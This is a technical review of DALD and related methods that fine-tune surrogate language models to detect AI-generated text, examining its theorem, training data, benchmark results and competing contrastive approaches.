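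The limit on $\mu$ is also too loose. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the divergence to 0.02 nats, a much closer match than the 0.18 in the three-token example. Then $T$ can be as high as 0.1. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the two entropies can differ by up to

$$0.1 \times \log(31{,}999) + h(0.1) = 1.04 + 0.33 \approx 1.36 \text{ nats per token.}$$

To compare this with the gap it is meant to preserve, we convert $\Delta$ from standard deviations to nats. For a text of 200 tokens, a gap of 3, and an assumed standard deviation of 2 nats at each position, the gap is $3 \times 2 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 85$ nats, or 0.42 per token. The theorem allows an error of only a third of that, 0.14, so the limit on $\mu$ alone is nearly ten times too large. To bring it down to 0.14, fine-tuning would have to reduce the divergence to about 0.00015 nats, which would take roughly 17,000 times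 as many examples by the proof's $1/\varepsilon^2$ rule.

Sason also proves tighter versions, but the argument still fails with them. If no token's probability differs by more than 0.02 between the models, the limit becomes 1.20 nats. It falls to 1.06 nats if, in addition, no token is more than twice as likely under one model as under the other.

These are worst cases, and a real surrogate's entropy should be much closer to the target's. The original limit of 1.36 nats is reached only in cases such as a target that is certain of one token and a surrogate that gives that token 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 31,999. That pair has a divergence of 0.11, so it cannot occur when the divergence is 0.02. In the three-token example, a surrogate with probabilities (0.6, 0.26, 0.14) also has a $T$ of 0.1 and a divergence of about 0.02, and its entropy differs from the target's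 by only 0.13 nats.

The proof doesn't bound the change in $\sigma$, even though the score is divided by it. In the three-token example, $\sigma$ was 0.70 when the target scored its own text and 0.28 with the surrogate (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). With the same numerator, the smaller $\sigma$ would multiply the score by 2.5.

Finally, Zeng and colleagues probably inverted a fraction in the theorem's sample size. They give the sample size as at least a polynomial in $\Delta/L$, where $L$ is the length of the text, so a smaller gap would need fewer examples. But a smaller gap must need more, because it leaves less room for error. Working through their steps gives a sample size that grows roughly as $(L/\Delta)^4$, so halving the gap requires about 16 times as many examples.

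The theorem's limit is also stricter than detection requires. If fine-tuning raised every score by 2, for human and machine texts alike, it could violate the limit without changing how the texts rank. DALD may still work, but the case for it rests on the experiments. The theorem doesn't explain their results or show how much text is enough for fine-tuning.

### Finding text from the right version

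Zeng and colleagues say that the training text should come from exactly the same version of the model as the text to be detected. They report filtering WildChat by date to get text from GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 and GPT-4-0613. GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 produced a quarter of the conversations, so its text is easy to find. But Zhao and colleagues, who collected WildChat, list only three versions of GPT-4, from March 2023, November 2023 and January 2024, and GPT-4-0613 is not among them. Their GPT-4 chatbot also had no traffic from July to October 2023, just after GPT-4-0613 came out, because they had suspended it for budget reasons.

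The surrogate for GPT-4 was therefore probably fine-tuned on text from a version other than GPT-4-0613. This doesn't invalidate its detection results on GPT-4-0613, and suggests matching the exact version matters less than Zeng and colleagues thought.

Text without a reliable version label is hard to use, because a model's statements about its own version can be wrong. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the WildChat conversations, warns that GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3 in them. Dates help only if the collector knows which version was in use at the time.

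Public logs also lack text from the newest models. WildChat-4.8M, a larger release that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses, ends on 31 July 2025, so it has nothing from GPT-5 or later models. Its last months also contain huge spikes in daily traffic, much of it apparently not real conversation, so a random sample from that period might not represent how the model normally writes. For open targets, *WildChat-50m* (2025) supplies responses from more than 50 models, with 0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters. Because researchers can compute these models' true probabilities, they could use the responses to measure how closely a tuned surrogate matches its target.

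For a current closed model, the API is the most dependable source of text. The user can request a dated version by name, choose the prompts and record the sampling settings. This only works while the company still offers that version, so anyone who expects to need an adapter for it later should collect the text early.

### Prompts and permission

WildChat's prompts are also unlike most situations in which people want to detect AI text. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, Zhao and colleagues classified 61.9% of opening prompts as requests for creative writing or help with writing, 13.6% as analysis or explanation, and only 6.3% as factual questions. Just over half of all turns are in English. Zeng and colleagues tested the surrogate on texts written to different instructions, such as answering a biomedical question in about 50 words or writing a news article that begins with a given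 phrase.

Some patterns in the target's writing appear across different kinds of requests, but the technical vocabulary it uses in medical answers may hardly appear in 5,000 random chats. A school could instead buy responses to its own essay questions. These would match the subject better, but the surrogate might then suit only those questions.

Training a surrogate on a model's output may also breach the provider's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. A detector doesn't compete with a chatbot, but DALD's training step is nearly the same as the one that produced the chatbot WildLlama. Whether the purpose makes a difference is a legal question. In their publication checklist, Zeng and colleagues marked the item on licences as not applicable because they used public resources. WildChat-4.8M has an open licence that requires attribution.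 Someone who downloads it may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms, while someone who buys 5,000 responses through OpenAI's API has agreed to them.

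## How much of the gap does fine-tuning close?

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning removed most of a surrogate's ranking errors. Other researchers found a much smaller benefit, and in some tests they found none.

No published result measures the gap itself. Measuring it would require scoring the same texts with the target's own probabilities, with an untuned surrogate, and with that surrogate after tuning. This is impossible for GPT-4 and Claude. Zeng and colleagues did test an open target, Llama-3-8B, but they compared DALD only with other black-box detectors. Their figures therefore show how close a tuned surrogate comes to perfect detection, which may be impossible for some texts even with the target's own probabilities.

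### Results with Fast-DetectGPT

Zeng and colleagues copied the test design of Fast-DetectGPT. They drew 150 human texts at random from each of three collections: news, stories and biomedical answers. The target model wrote a counterpart to each text at a temperature of 0.8, given either the same question or the text's first 30 tokens. The table compares standard Fast-DetectGPT, which scores with GPT-Neo-2.7B, and DALD, which scores with a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.

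| Target | Subject | Fast-DetectGPT | DALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Biomedical | 0.931 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4 | Biomedical | 0.818 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4 | News | 0.914 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4 | Stories | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Biomedical | 0.890 | 0.963 |
| Claude 3 Opus | News | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Stories | 0.945 | 0.998 |
| Average | | 0.919 | 0.986 |

On GPT-4's biomedical answers, Fast-DetectGPT ranks a human text as more machine-like than a machine text in about 18% of pairs, and DALD does so in about 2%. Over all seven tests, the average error rate falls from 8.1% to 1.4%, so DALD eliminates about five-sixths of the errors. The improvement is largest where Fast-DetectGPT does worst. On GPT-3.5's news and stories, Fast-DetectGPT already misranked fewer than 1% of pairs.

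### Changing the model and tuning it

DALD differs from the standard detector in two ways: it uses a different surrogate, and it tunes that surrogate. The table above can't show which change produced the improvement, but other results in the paper can. One table has a row labelled "Baseline" whose scores on Claude's text differ by only about 0.001 from those of an untuned Llama-2-7B elsewhere in the paper, so the row almost certainly describes that model. Zeng and colleagues also ran DetectGPT and DNA-GPT with Llama-2-7B before and after tuning. These are the averages over the same seven tests:

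| Detector | GPT-Neo, untuned | Llama-2-7B, untuned | Llama-2-7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.744 | 0.731 | 0.836 |
| DNA-GPT | 0.803 | 0.893 | 0.931 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.919 | 0.867 | 0.986 |

Switching to untuned Llama-2 lowers Fast-DetectGPT's score by 0.05, and tuning then raises it by 0.12, so the headline comparison understates how much tuning improved Llama-2. On GPT-4's news articles, tuning raised Fast-DetectGPT's score from 0.707 to 0.995. DNA-GPT gains 0.09 from the switch to Llama-2 and only 0.04 from tuning. DetectGPT gains 0.10 from tuning but remains less accurate than untuned Fast-DetectGPT. On GPT-4's biomedical answers, tuning raises DetectGPT's score from 0.529 to 0.703 and DNA-GPT's from 0.895 to 0.988.

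(The paper's own before-and-after comparison for Fast-DetectGPT is misleading. Zeng and colleagues say that it uses Llama-2-7B throughout, but the "before" scores are identical to those of the standard GPT-Neo detector.)

If untuned Llama-2 is a poor surrogate for Fast-DetectGPT, part of DALD's success could come from making up for that poor choice. Zeng and colleagues tested this indirectly by tuning three different surrogates and scoring Claude 3 Opus text with each.

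| Surrogate | Biomedical | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.890 → 0.900 | 0.983 → 0.985 | 0.945 → 0.952 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.888 → 0.942 | 0.913 → 0.977 | 0.924 → 0.996 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.776 → 0.910 | 0.939 → 0.989 | 0.883 → 0.997 |

The paper concludes that the method works with any open surrogate. But GPT-Neo, the only model that can be compared directly with the standard detector, gains 0.01 or less on every subject. It had little room to improve on news, but on biomedical answers it started level with Llama-2 and gained about a fifth as much. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-Neo is smaller and older, so it may learn less from the same examples, or the training settings may suit the Llama models better. A tuned Llama model isn't always the better choice either, since untuned GPT-Neo still beats tuned Llama-2 on news written by Claude in this table.

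### Sampling error and inconsistent figures

The paper gives no error bars. With $n$ texts in each class and an AUROC of $A$, the Hanley–McNeil approximation puts the standard error at

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{A(1-A) + (n-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} + \frac{2A^2}{1+A} - 2A^2\right)}$$

With 150 texts per class, the standard error is about 0.025 at an AUROC of 0.82, 0.019 at 0.89 and 0.009 at 0.98. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. Chance therefore can't explain the rise from 0.818 to 0.979 on GPT-4's biomedical answers, but it could easily explain the rise from 0.983 to 0.987 on Claude's news.

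GPT-Neo's small gains are harder to judge. The tuned and untuned versions scored the same texts, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect both. The difference between their results is therefore more reliable than either result alone, but we can't calculate how much more without the scores of individual texts. All three gains are positive, which suggests a small real effect.

Zeng and colleagues repeated four of their tests with 300 and 500 texts instead of 150, and DALD's scores changed by less than 0.005. Its high scores are therefore not due to a lucky sample.

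Repeating the training may matter more than adding test texts. DALD's score on Claude's biomedical answers is 0.963 in the main table and 0.942 in the comparison of surrogates, although both use a Llama-2-7B tuned for Claude. The untuned scores in the two places are almost identical, so the test texts were probably the same and the training probably differed, perhaps in the random selection of examples or the settings. The discrepancy of 0.02 is twice the largest gain for GPT-Neo, and Zeng and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

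An appendix table of areas under the precision–recall curve appears to contain a copying error. Its mean log-likelihood scores for GPT-4 and Claude are identical to four decimal places on all three subjects. This doesn't affect the AUROC results, but it is a reason not to rely on that table.

The standard detector's score also varies between studies. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running many detectors on common data, includes results for untuned Fast-DetectGPT on the same three collections. The detector scored 0.690 on GPT-4's biomedical answers, compared with 0.818 in Zeng and colleagues' test, and 0.783 on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.931. These differences are too large to be sampling error alone, and probably reflect different model versions, prompts or settings. An improvement of 0.16 is therefore meaningful only if both detectors scored the same texts, as they did in Zeng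 and colleagues' experiment.

### German, code and edited text

Zeng and colleagues also tested DALD on German text, using GPT-4 to continue 150 human texts from a translation dataset. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.881, while DALD scored 0.996 with a surrogate trained separately for German.

DALD also tested detection on code, using GPT-4's solutions to 150 programming problems. With a surrogate tuned on GPT-4's general chat responses and given no special training on code, the AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.908. As expected for code, this was well below DALD's results on GPT-4's English text.

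Their largest test used *RAID*, a benchmark covering many kinds of writing, with 1,000 human texts and 1,000 GPT-4 texts per category.

| Kind of text | Fast-DetectGPT | DALD |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 0.855 | 0.971 |
| News | 0.912 | 0.957 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.860 | 0.988 |
| Book summaries | 0.912 | 0.968 |
| Recipes | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Reddit posts | 0.913 | 0.986 |

With this many texts, sampling error is below 0.01, so the gains are clear in every category. But this comparison, like those for German and code, has no separate result for untuned Llama-2, so none of them shows how much of the gain came from tuning.

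DALD was less accurate on text from some open models. It scored 0.773 on biomedical answers by Mistral-7B and 0.935 on those by Llama-3-8B, where Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.912.

To test edited text, Zeng and colleagues removed five-word spans from GPT-4's biomedical answers and had T5 fill the gaps, replacing between 10% and 50% of each text. Fast-DetectGPT and DNA-GPT both did better with the tuned surrogate at every level. Even with half the text replaced, the tuned versions did better than the untuned versions did on the original answers. This is encouraging, but the untuned detectors were already weak on those answers, and gap-filling preserves the rest of the wording, unlike full paraphrasing or translation.

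### How much training text is enough

Zeng and colleagues varied the number of GPT-4 responses used to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Both models matched the baseline after about 500 to 1,000 examples, reached their best results at around 2,000 and stayed stable after that. The main experiments used 5,000, which was more than necessary.

An untuned model matches its own accuracy with no examples, so the "baseline" must be another detector, presumably standard Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo. If so, the first several hundred examples only made up for the accuracy lost by switching from GPT-Neo to a Llama model. Someone who can collect only 300 responses from a new model might then do better with untuned GPT-Neo.

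Even a small research group could afford to buy two thousand responses from each new version. However, the estimate applies to one target and two related surrogates, and a target whose style differs more from the surrogate's might require more text.

### Models that the surrogate has not seen

Zeng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B only on GPT-4 responses, which they describe as coming from the June 2023 version. They then tested it on text from other models to see whether one surrogate could work when the source model is unknown.

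| Target | Biomedical | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.978 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| GPT-4o | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The same surrogate scored between 0.986 and 0.991 on biomedical answers from three versions of GPT-3.5. Tuning probably helped on one of these, the November 2023 version, because the fixed GPT-Neo surrogate had done particularly badly on it. For the later GPT models in the table, Zeng and colleagues don't report how the untuned surrogate performed on the same texts. Accuracy stayed high across versions, but it's unclear how much of it came from fine-tuning.

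In detecting Claude's text, a surrogate tuned on GPT-4 text worked at least as well as one tuned on Claude's own text. The surrogate tuned on GPT-4 text scored 0.988 on biomedical answers and 0.999 on news, while the one tuned on Claude's text scored 0.963 and 0.987. The two scored equally on stories.

They also tried training on a mix of responses from two or three target models, keeping the total at about 5,000. They report that mixing improved accuracy on almost every test, but no score changed by more than 0.003 compared with training on GPT-4 alone, which is well within sampling error. Mixing did no harm, but the experiment gives no good reason to expect it to help.

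### A test on eight closed models

*kNNProxy* reports the most detailed outside test. It ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with the surrogate that Zeng and colleagues released, a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on GPT-4 text. The test texts came from Mix8, the set of texts from eight commercial models, and each score is an average over three subjects.

| Target | Fast-DetectGPT, standard | Fast-DetectGPT, DALD surrogate | Binoculars, standard | Binoculars, DALD surrogate |
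|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.949 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.960 |
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.981 | 0.868 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.926 | 0.966 | 0.981 | 0.940 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.948 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.807 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.810 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.854 | 0.811 | 0.966 | 0.689 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.810 | 0.899 | 0.971 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.955 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.937 |
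| Average | 0.893 | 0.923 | 0.974 | 0.866 |

With Fast-DetectGPT, the tuned surrogate raised the average by 0.03 and eliminated about 28% of the ranking errors, compared with 83% in Zeng and colleagues' main tests. The gains were largest on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the surrogate was not trained on text from either. It brought no improvement on GPT-4, whose text it was trained on, and did worse than the standard detector on GPT-4 Turbo.

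The GPT-4 result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, because the two tests have nearly the same design. Both used 150 human texts from each of the same three collections of news, stories and biomedical answers. Standard Fast-DetectGPT scored about the same in both, averaging 0.895 in Zeng and colleagues' test and 0.900 here, but DALD averaged 0.991 in their test and 0.899 here. Averaging over the three collections reduces the standard error to about 0.01 for scores near 0.9, so chance can't explain the difference in DALD's scores.

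The results for GPT-4 Turbo conflict in a similar way. Its Mix8 texts are news, stories and scientific abstracts. Zeng and colleagues report 0.987 on news and 0.992 on stories for the April 2024 version. If those two scores had held in Mix8, an average of 0.811 would require a score of about 0.45 on abstracts. Yet DALD scored 0.988 on GPT-4's abstracts in *RAID*. The surrogate must have done much worse on at least one of these kinds of text than the original results suggest.

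Differences in setup may explain part of this. *kNNProxy*'s version of DALD uses an untuned sampling model, which gives different values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a tuned one. The versions of GPT-4, the prompts and the sampling settings may also have differed. To find the cause, someone would have to run the released surrogate on both sets of texts with the same code.

Mix8 also gives an estimate of how well white-box detection might work. Fast-DetectGPT scored between 0.965 and 0.972 on GPT-4's text when it used *Glimpse*'s estimates of GPT-4's probabilities. A surrogate that closed the gap would raise the score from 0.900 to about 0.97, whereas DALD left it at 0.899. The estimate is rough because *Glimpse* approximates most of each distribution, but it suggests that the mismatch lowered the standard detector's AUROC by several points and that DALD recovered none of them on GPT-4.

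Binoculars did worse with the DALD surrogate than with its standard setup on every target, and its average fell from 0.974 to 0.866. This doesn't prove that fine-tuning did any harm, because the DALD version also changes the base model, replacing the usual Falcon pair with an untuned Llama-2-7B and the tuned one. A fair test of tuning would also need Binoculars with two untuned Llama models, or with a Falcon model tuned on GPT-4 text.

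Without any fine-tuning, standard Binoculars beat DALD with Fast-DetectGPT on all eight targets. Zeng and colleagues left Binoculars out of their main comparison, which therefore overstates DALD's advantage over other detectors.

### Larger and more varied collections

*MAGA-Bench* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 72,000 human and 72,000 machine texts in English. Twelve language models wrote the machine texts from the titles of human ones, in genres such as news, reviews and encyclopedia articles. Another version of the benchmark uses role-playing prompts, self-revision and training against a detector to make the machine texts more human-like. The researchers also tested the detectors on samples from four older datasets.

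*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), which has the same first author as the DALD paper, compares a new detector with existing ones on three other large collections. DeepFake contains text from 27 models. The multilingual part of *M4* covers nine languages and includes paraphrased text. *RAID* has text from 11 models, much of it deliberately altered. The DALD surrogate in these tests was the Llama-2-7B tuned on GPT-4 text, which the researchers chose because it had transferred best to other models. The table gives the AUROC for both studies.

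| Test | Fast-DetectGPT | DALD | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGA-Bench*, ordinary machine text | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.868 |
| *MAGA-Bench*, more human-like text | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.797 |
| Four older datasets, average | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.856 |
| DeepFake | 0.603 | 0.562 | 0.617 |
| *M4*, multilingual | 0.877 | 0.632 | 0.877 |
| *RAID* | 0.776 | 0.594 | 0.824 |

In the tests by Song and colleagues, DALD and untuned Fast-DetectGPT perform almost the same. With 72,000 texts per class, the standard error is about 0.001, so DALD's small lead on ordinary machine text may be real, but it is too small to justify fine-tuning. These results deserve particular weight because Song and colleagues were building a benchmark, not promoting another way to align a surrogate. By contrast, *kNNProxy* and *Human Texts Are Outliers* both compare DALD with new methods of their own.

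The losses in *Human Texts Are Outliers* are much larger, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The results table gives Fast-DetectGPT 0.603 on DeepFake and 0.877 on *M4*, while the text gives 0.783 and 0.661. DALD scores below both figures on each collection, but its disadvantage on *M4* is either 0.03 or 0.25, depending on which figure is right.

The *RAID* result shows that DALD's advantage over Fast-DetectGPT depends on the texts tested. On GPT-4's text alone, Zeng and colleagues found an average of 0.978 for DALD and 0.894 for Fast-DetectGPT. With all 11 models and the altered texts included, DALD fell to 0.594 and Fast-DetectGPT to 0.776. Many of the other models in *RAID* are older or had no chat training, including GPT-2 XL and the base versions of Mistral-7B and MPT-30B. A surrogate that has learned to predict GPT-4's answers may give such text lower scores than an untuned one.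 The alterations could also affect the tuned surrogate more, and the published averages don't separate these explanations.

Except for the GPT-4 texts in Mix8, all of this outside evidence comes from using a surrogate on text from models other than the one it learned from. Zeng and colleagues recommend collecting responses from each target model and tuning a separate surrogate for it, but nobody in these studies did so. The results are therefore strong evidence against using one tuned surrogate as a universal detector, but weaker evidence against tuning one for a known target.

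These experiments also provide little evidence about current models. The newest targets in Mix8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from around the beginning of 2025, and those in Zeng and colleagues' tests are older. Song and colleagues chose recent models where they could, but their averages combine all 12. Neither Mix8 nor the original tests include GPT-5, and most of the classifiers trained on earlier OpenAI models failed on abstracts that GPT-5 had rewritten. The experiments therefore didn't test whether a surrogate tuned on GPT-4 would work on GPT-5's text, or whether one tuned on 2,000 GPT-5 responses would.

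## Does fine-tuning work because the surrogate imitates the target?

Fine-tuning may help because the surrogate comes to match the particular model whose text it trained on, as DALD's name and theorem imply. Or the surrogate may learn patterns that are common in text from recent chatbots but rare in human writing, in which case text from almost any good chatbot would work for training. If matching the particular model matters most, a detector needs new training text for every new model version. Otherwise, one tuned surrogate can work across many releases, but it will fail on a model whose text lacks those patterns.

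Under both explanations, fine-tuning on GPT-4's text should help detect GPT-4's text. To tell them apart, we need tests where the training text comes from a model other than the target.

### Signs of imitation

The most direct evidence for matching comes from curvature plots for the biomedical passages on which GPT-2's scores differed so much from Llama-3's. After Zeng and colleagues tuned GPT-2, the distribution of its scores looked much more like Llama-3's.

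But the plots compare one score per passage, not next-token probabilities. Two models can give a passage similar scores and still assign different probabilities to many of its words. GPT-2 tuned on another chatbot's text might have produced a similar plot, but Zeng and colleagues don't show that comparison.

Better evidence that a surrogate learns something specific to its target comes from *kNNProxy*, which adjusts a surrogate's probabilities using a store of the target's text instead of fine-tuning. The researchers built one store for each of the four models in DetectRL and attributed each machine text to the model whose store made it most probable. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for Llama-2-70B, at 94%, and most errors confused Claude Instant with Llama-2 or PaLM 2. The adapted surrogates therefore picked up differences between targets,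 but a detector may not need those differences to tell a chatbot from a person.

### Training on another company's text

The transfer tests by Zeng and colleagues show how much of the gain depends on tuning the surrogate on the target's own text. On text by Claude 3 Opus, untuned Llama-2-7B averaged 0.909. Tuning it on GPT-4's text raised this to 0.995, and tuning it on Claude's text instead raised it to 0.998. Text from another company's model therefore gave about 97% of the improvement that Claude's own text did. With scores this close to 1, a small benefit from matching the target would be hard to see. It would also be smaller than the paper's unexplained variation on Claude's biomedical answers, where Llama-2-7B tuned on Claude's own text has scores from 0.942 to 0.994.

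Zeng and colleagues conclude that closed models tend to have similar distributions. If so, the two explanations overlap, because a surrogate that imitates GPT-4 also imitates Claude to some extent.

*kNNProxy* tested the choice of training text more systematically by building the store from five sources. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of source and target.

| Source of the stored text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
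|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.943 | 0.867 | 0.916 | 0.937 | 0.797 |
| PaLM | 0.955 | 0.908 | 0.916 | 0.940 | 0.825 |
| Llama | 0.961 | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.968 | 0.932 | 0.937 | 0.952 | 0.857 |
| GPT-4 | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.888 |

Fine-tuning the surrogate on GPT-4's text gave the best detection for every target. The AUROC for detecting Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.966 with GPT-4's text and 0.916 with Claude's. GPT-4's text also worked better than GPT-3.5's for detecting GPT-3.5.

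The sources differ in more than the model that wrote them, so this is weaker evidence against matching than it looks. The GPT-4 text came from WildChat, which covers a broad range of requests. The other four sources have the same names as the models in DetectRL. If their text came from that benchmark, "Claude" means Claude Instant, an earlier model than Claude 3 Sonnet, and the text covers only four subjects and includes deliberate edits. The amount of text may matter too. In a separate test, enlarging the store from 10,000 entries to 6 million raised the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.943, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst sources in the table (0.953 and 0.897 on average).

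The table also shows a slight sign that matching helps. Claude's text did worse than the average of PaLM's and Llama's by 0.015 to 0.038 on the three targets from other companies, but by less than 0.01 on the two Claude targets. Coming from the same company as the target may therefore add about 0.02, although the paper gives no error bars. That is less than half the advantage GPT-4's text had on Claude 3 Sonnet.

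The example about health care in Kenya is also hard to explain by imitation. A surrogate that becomes more like GPT-4 should, on average, assign higher probability to GPT-4's writing. But fine-tuning lowered the probability of GPT-4's answer, and detection improved only because the probability of the human answer fell more.

### Why a perfect match need not be best

Even a surrogate that reproduced the target exactly might not give the best score, because the gap depends on how much the surrogate favours the tokens that the target overuses, not on how closely it matches the target. In the three-token example, the target's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and people's are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The table adds a surrogate that exaggerates the target's preferences. The AUROC is for a text with 25 independent positions.

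| Surrogate | Divergence from the target | Gap in nats | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a perfect match | 0 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.97 |

The exaggerated surrogate almost doubles both the gap and the spread of the scores, so it separates the texts as well as a perfect match does, but no better. The surrogate (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is about as far from the target but does worse, so the size of the mismatch alone doesn't predict how well a surrogate separates the texts.

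In other cases, a perfect match fails completely. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, imagine a language with only two words, "yes" and "no". If the detector has the machine's exact probabilities $q$, the gap is

$$G = \log\frac{q(\text{yes})}{q(\text{no})}\times\big(q(\text{yes}) - h(\text{yes})\big)$$

where $h$ again stands for people's word choices. If the machine uses each word half the time, the logarithm is zero, and so is the gap, however differently people speak. If the machine says "yes" 60% of the time and people say it 90% of the time, the gap is −0.12 nats. The detector then ranks people as more machine-like than the machine, because they are more predictable.

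The best possible score compares the two probabilities. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test catches more machine texts at a given false positive rate than one that uses the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_l \log\frac{q(x_l \mid x_{<l})}{h(x_l \mid x_{<l})}$$

Suppose the machine outputs "yes" half the time and people write it 90% of the time. Each "yes" then adds −0.59 to the score and each "no" adds 1.61. The gap is 0.88 nats, compared with zero for a perfect match.

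Imitating the target can at best supply $q$. DALD's training doesn't estimate $h$, and Fast-DetectGPT's $\mu$ doesn't replace it, because $\mu$ comes from a model's predictions, not from human writing. Omitting $h$ does little harm where people's choices are spread fairly evenly, since $\log h$ is then almost the same for every token. This is why the perfect match did so well in the three-token example. Omitting $h$ does more harm where people have strong habits of their own.

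### Training on pairs of human and machine text

Some methods train the surrogate on the difference between the two kinds of writing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate Before Detect*, took 500 human paragraphs from before 2019 and had GPT-3.5 polish each one. They then tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B to prefer the polished version $x_m$ to the human version $x_h$:

$$\max_s\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{s(x_m)}{s_0(x_m)} - \beta\log\frac{s(x_h)}{s_0(x_h)}\right)\right]$$

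Here $s_0$ is the surrogate before training, and a larger $\beta$ keeps $s$ closer to it. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The training method is direct preference optimisation, which is commonly used to tune chatbots towards answers that people like, but here the machine-written text is the preferred answer. Fast-DetectGPT then uses the tuned surrogate as usual.

Although the paper's title mentions imitation, its training teaches the surrogate to tell the two texts in a pair apart. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes each token's logit by $q(v) - s(v)$ on average, so it stops when the surrogate matches the target. Training on pairs pushes it in proportion to $q(v) - h(v)$, which is (+0.3, −0.1, −0.2) in the three-token example. This push continues even when the surrogate matches the target, and weakens only as the surrogate learns to distinguish the paired texts. Starting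 from a perfect match, three pushes of that size change (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.89, 0.08, 0.03), close to the exaggerated surrogate in the table. With unlimited independent pairs and a flexible enough model, $\beta\log(s/s_0)$ would converge to the log of the likelihood ratio, plus a constant.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is the closest these papers come to directly testing contrast against imitation. The test texts were human passages that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o had polished.

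| Training | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, three times the data | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning from preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| ORPO, another preference method | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| *Imitate Before Detect* | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse, and more data didn't help. The low scores for reinforcement learning suggest that the objective matters as well as the preference data.

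The comparison puts imitation at a disadvantage, however. A polished paragraph keeps much of the original author's content, so a surrogate that learns to predict it also learns to predict human writing. DALD trains on responses the target wrote itself and was tested mainly on such text. Of the surrogates, GPT-Neo also gained the least from DALD. The result is good evidence against plain fine-tuning for revised text, but it doesn't show that DALD fails on fully generated text.

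### Training the detector's score directly

Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, go further. They argue that a surrogate used only for detection has no reason to remain a good language model, so they drop the term that holds it close to its starting point. Their method, direct discrepancy learning, trains on the Fast-DetectGPT score $d$ itself:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,|d(x_h)| + |\gamma - d(x_m)|\,\big]$$

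The training moves human scores towards 0 and machine scores towards $\gamma$, which is set to 100. Machine text normally scores around 3, so a model that scored it anywhere near 100 would no longer resemble the target. Once $\gamma$ is out of reach, its exact value hardly matters, because the loss is an absolute difference and its gradient with respect to the score is the same size at any distance. Values of 100, 500 and 10,000 gave identical results.

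Fu and colleagues used GPT-Neo-2.7B and the same 500 pairs as *Imitate Before Detect*. They tested both methods on MIRAGE, their own benchmark, in which 17 models write new articles from a human opening or revise existing text.

| Task | Fast-DetectGPT | *Imitate Before Detect* | *DetectAnyLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a new article | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.953 |
| Polishing | 0.572 | 0.789 | 0.930 |
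| Paraphrasing | 0.546 | 0.783 | 0.923 |

The advantage holds for more than one surrogate. On paraphrased text in another part of the benchmark, replacing preference optimisation with direct discrepancy learning on the same data raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.937 with Qwen2-0.5B and from 0.837 to 0.891 with GPT-J. Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, performed best of the three surrogates.

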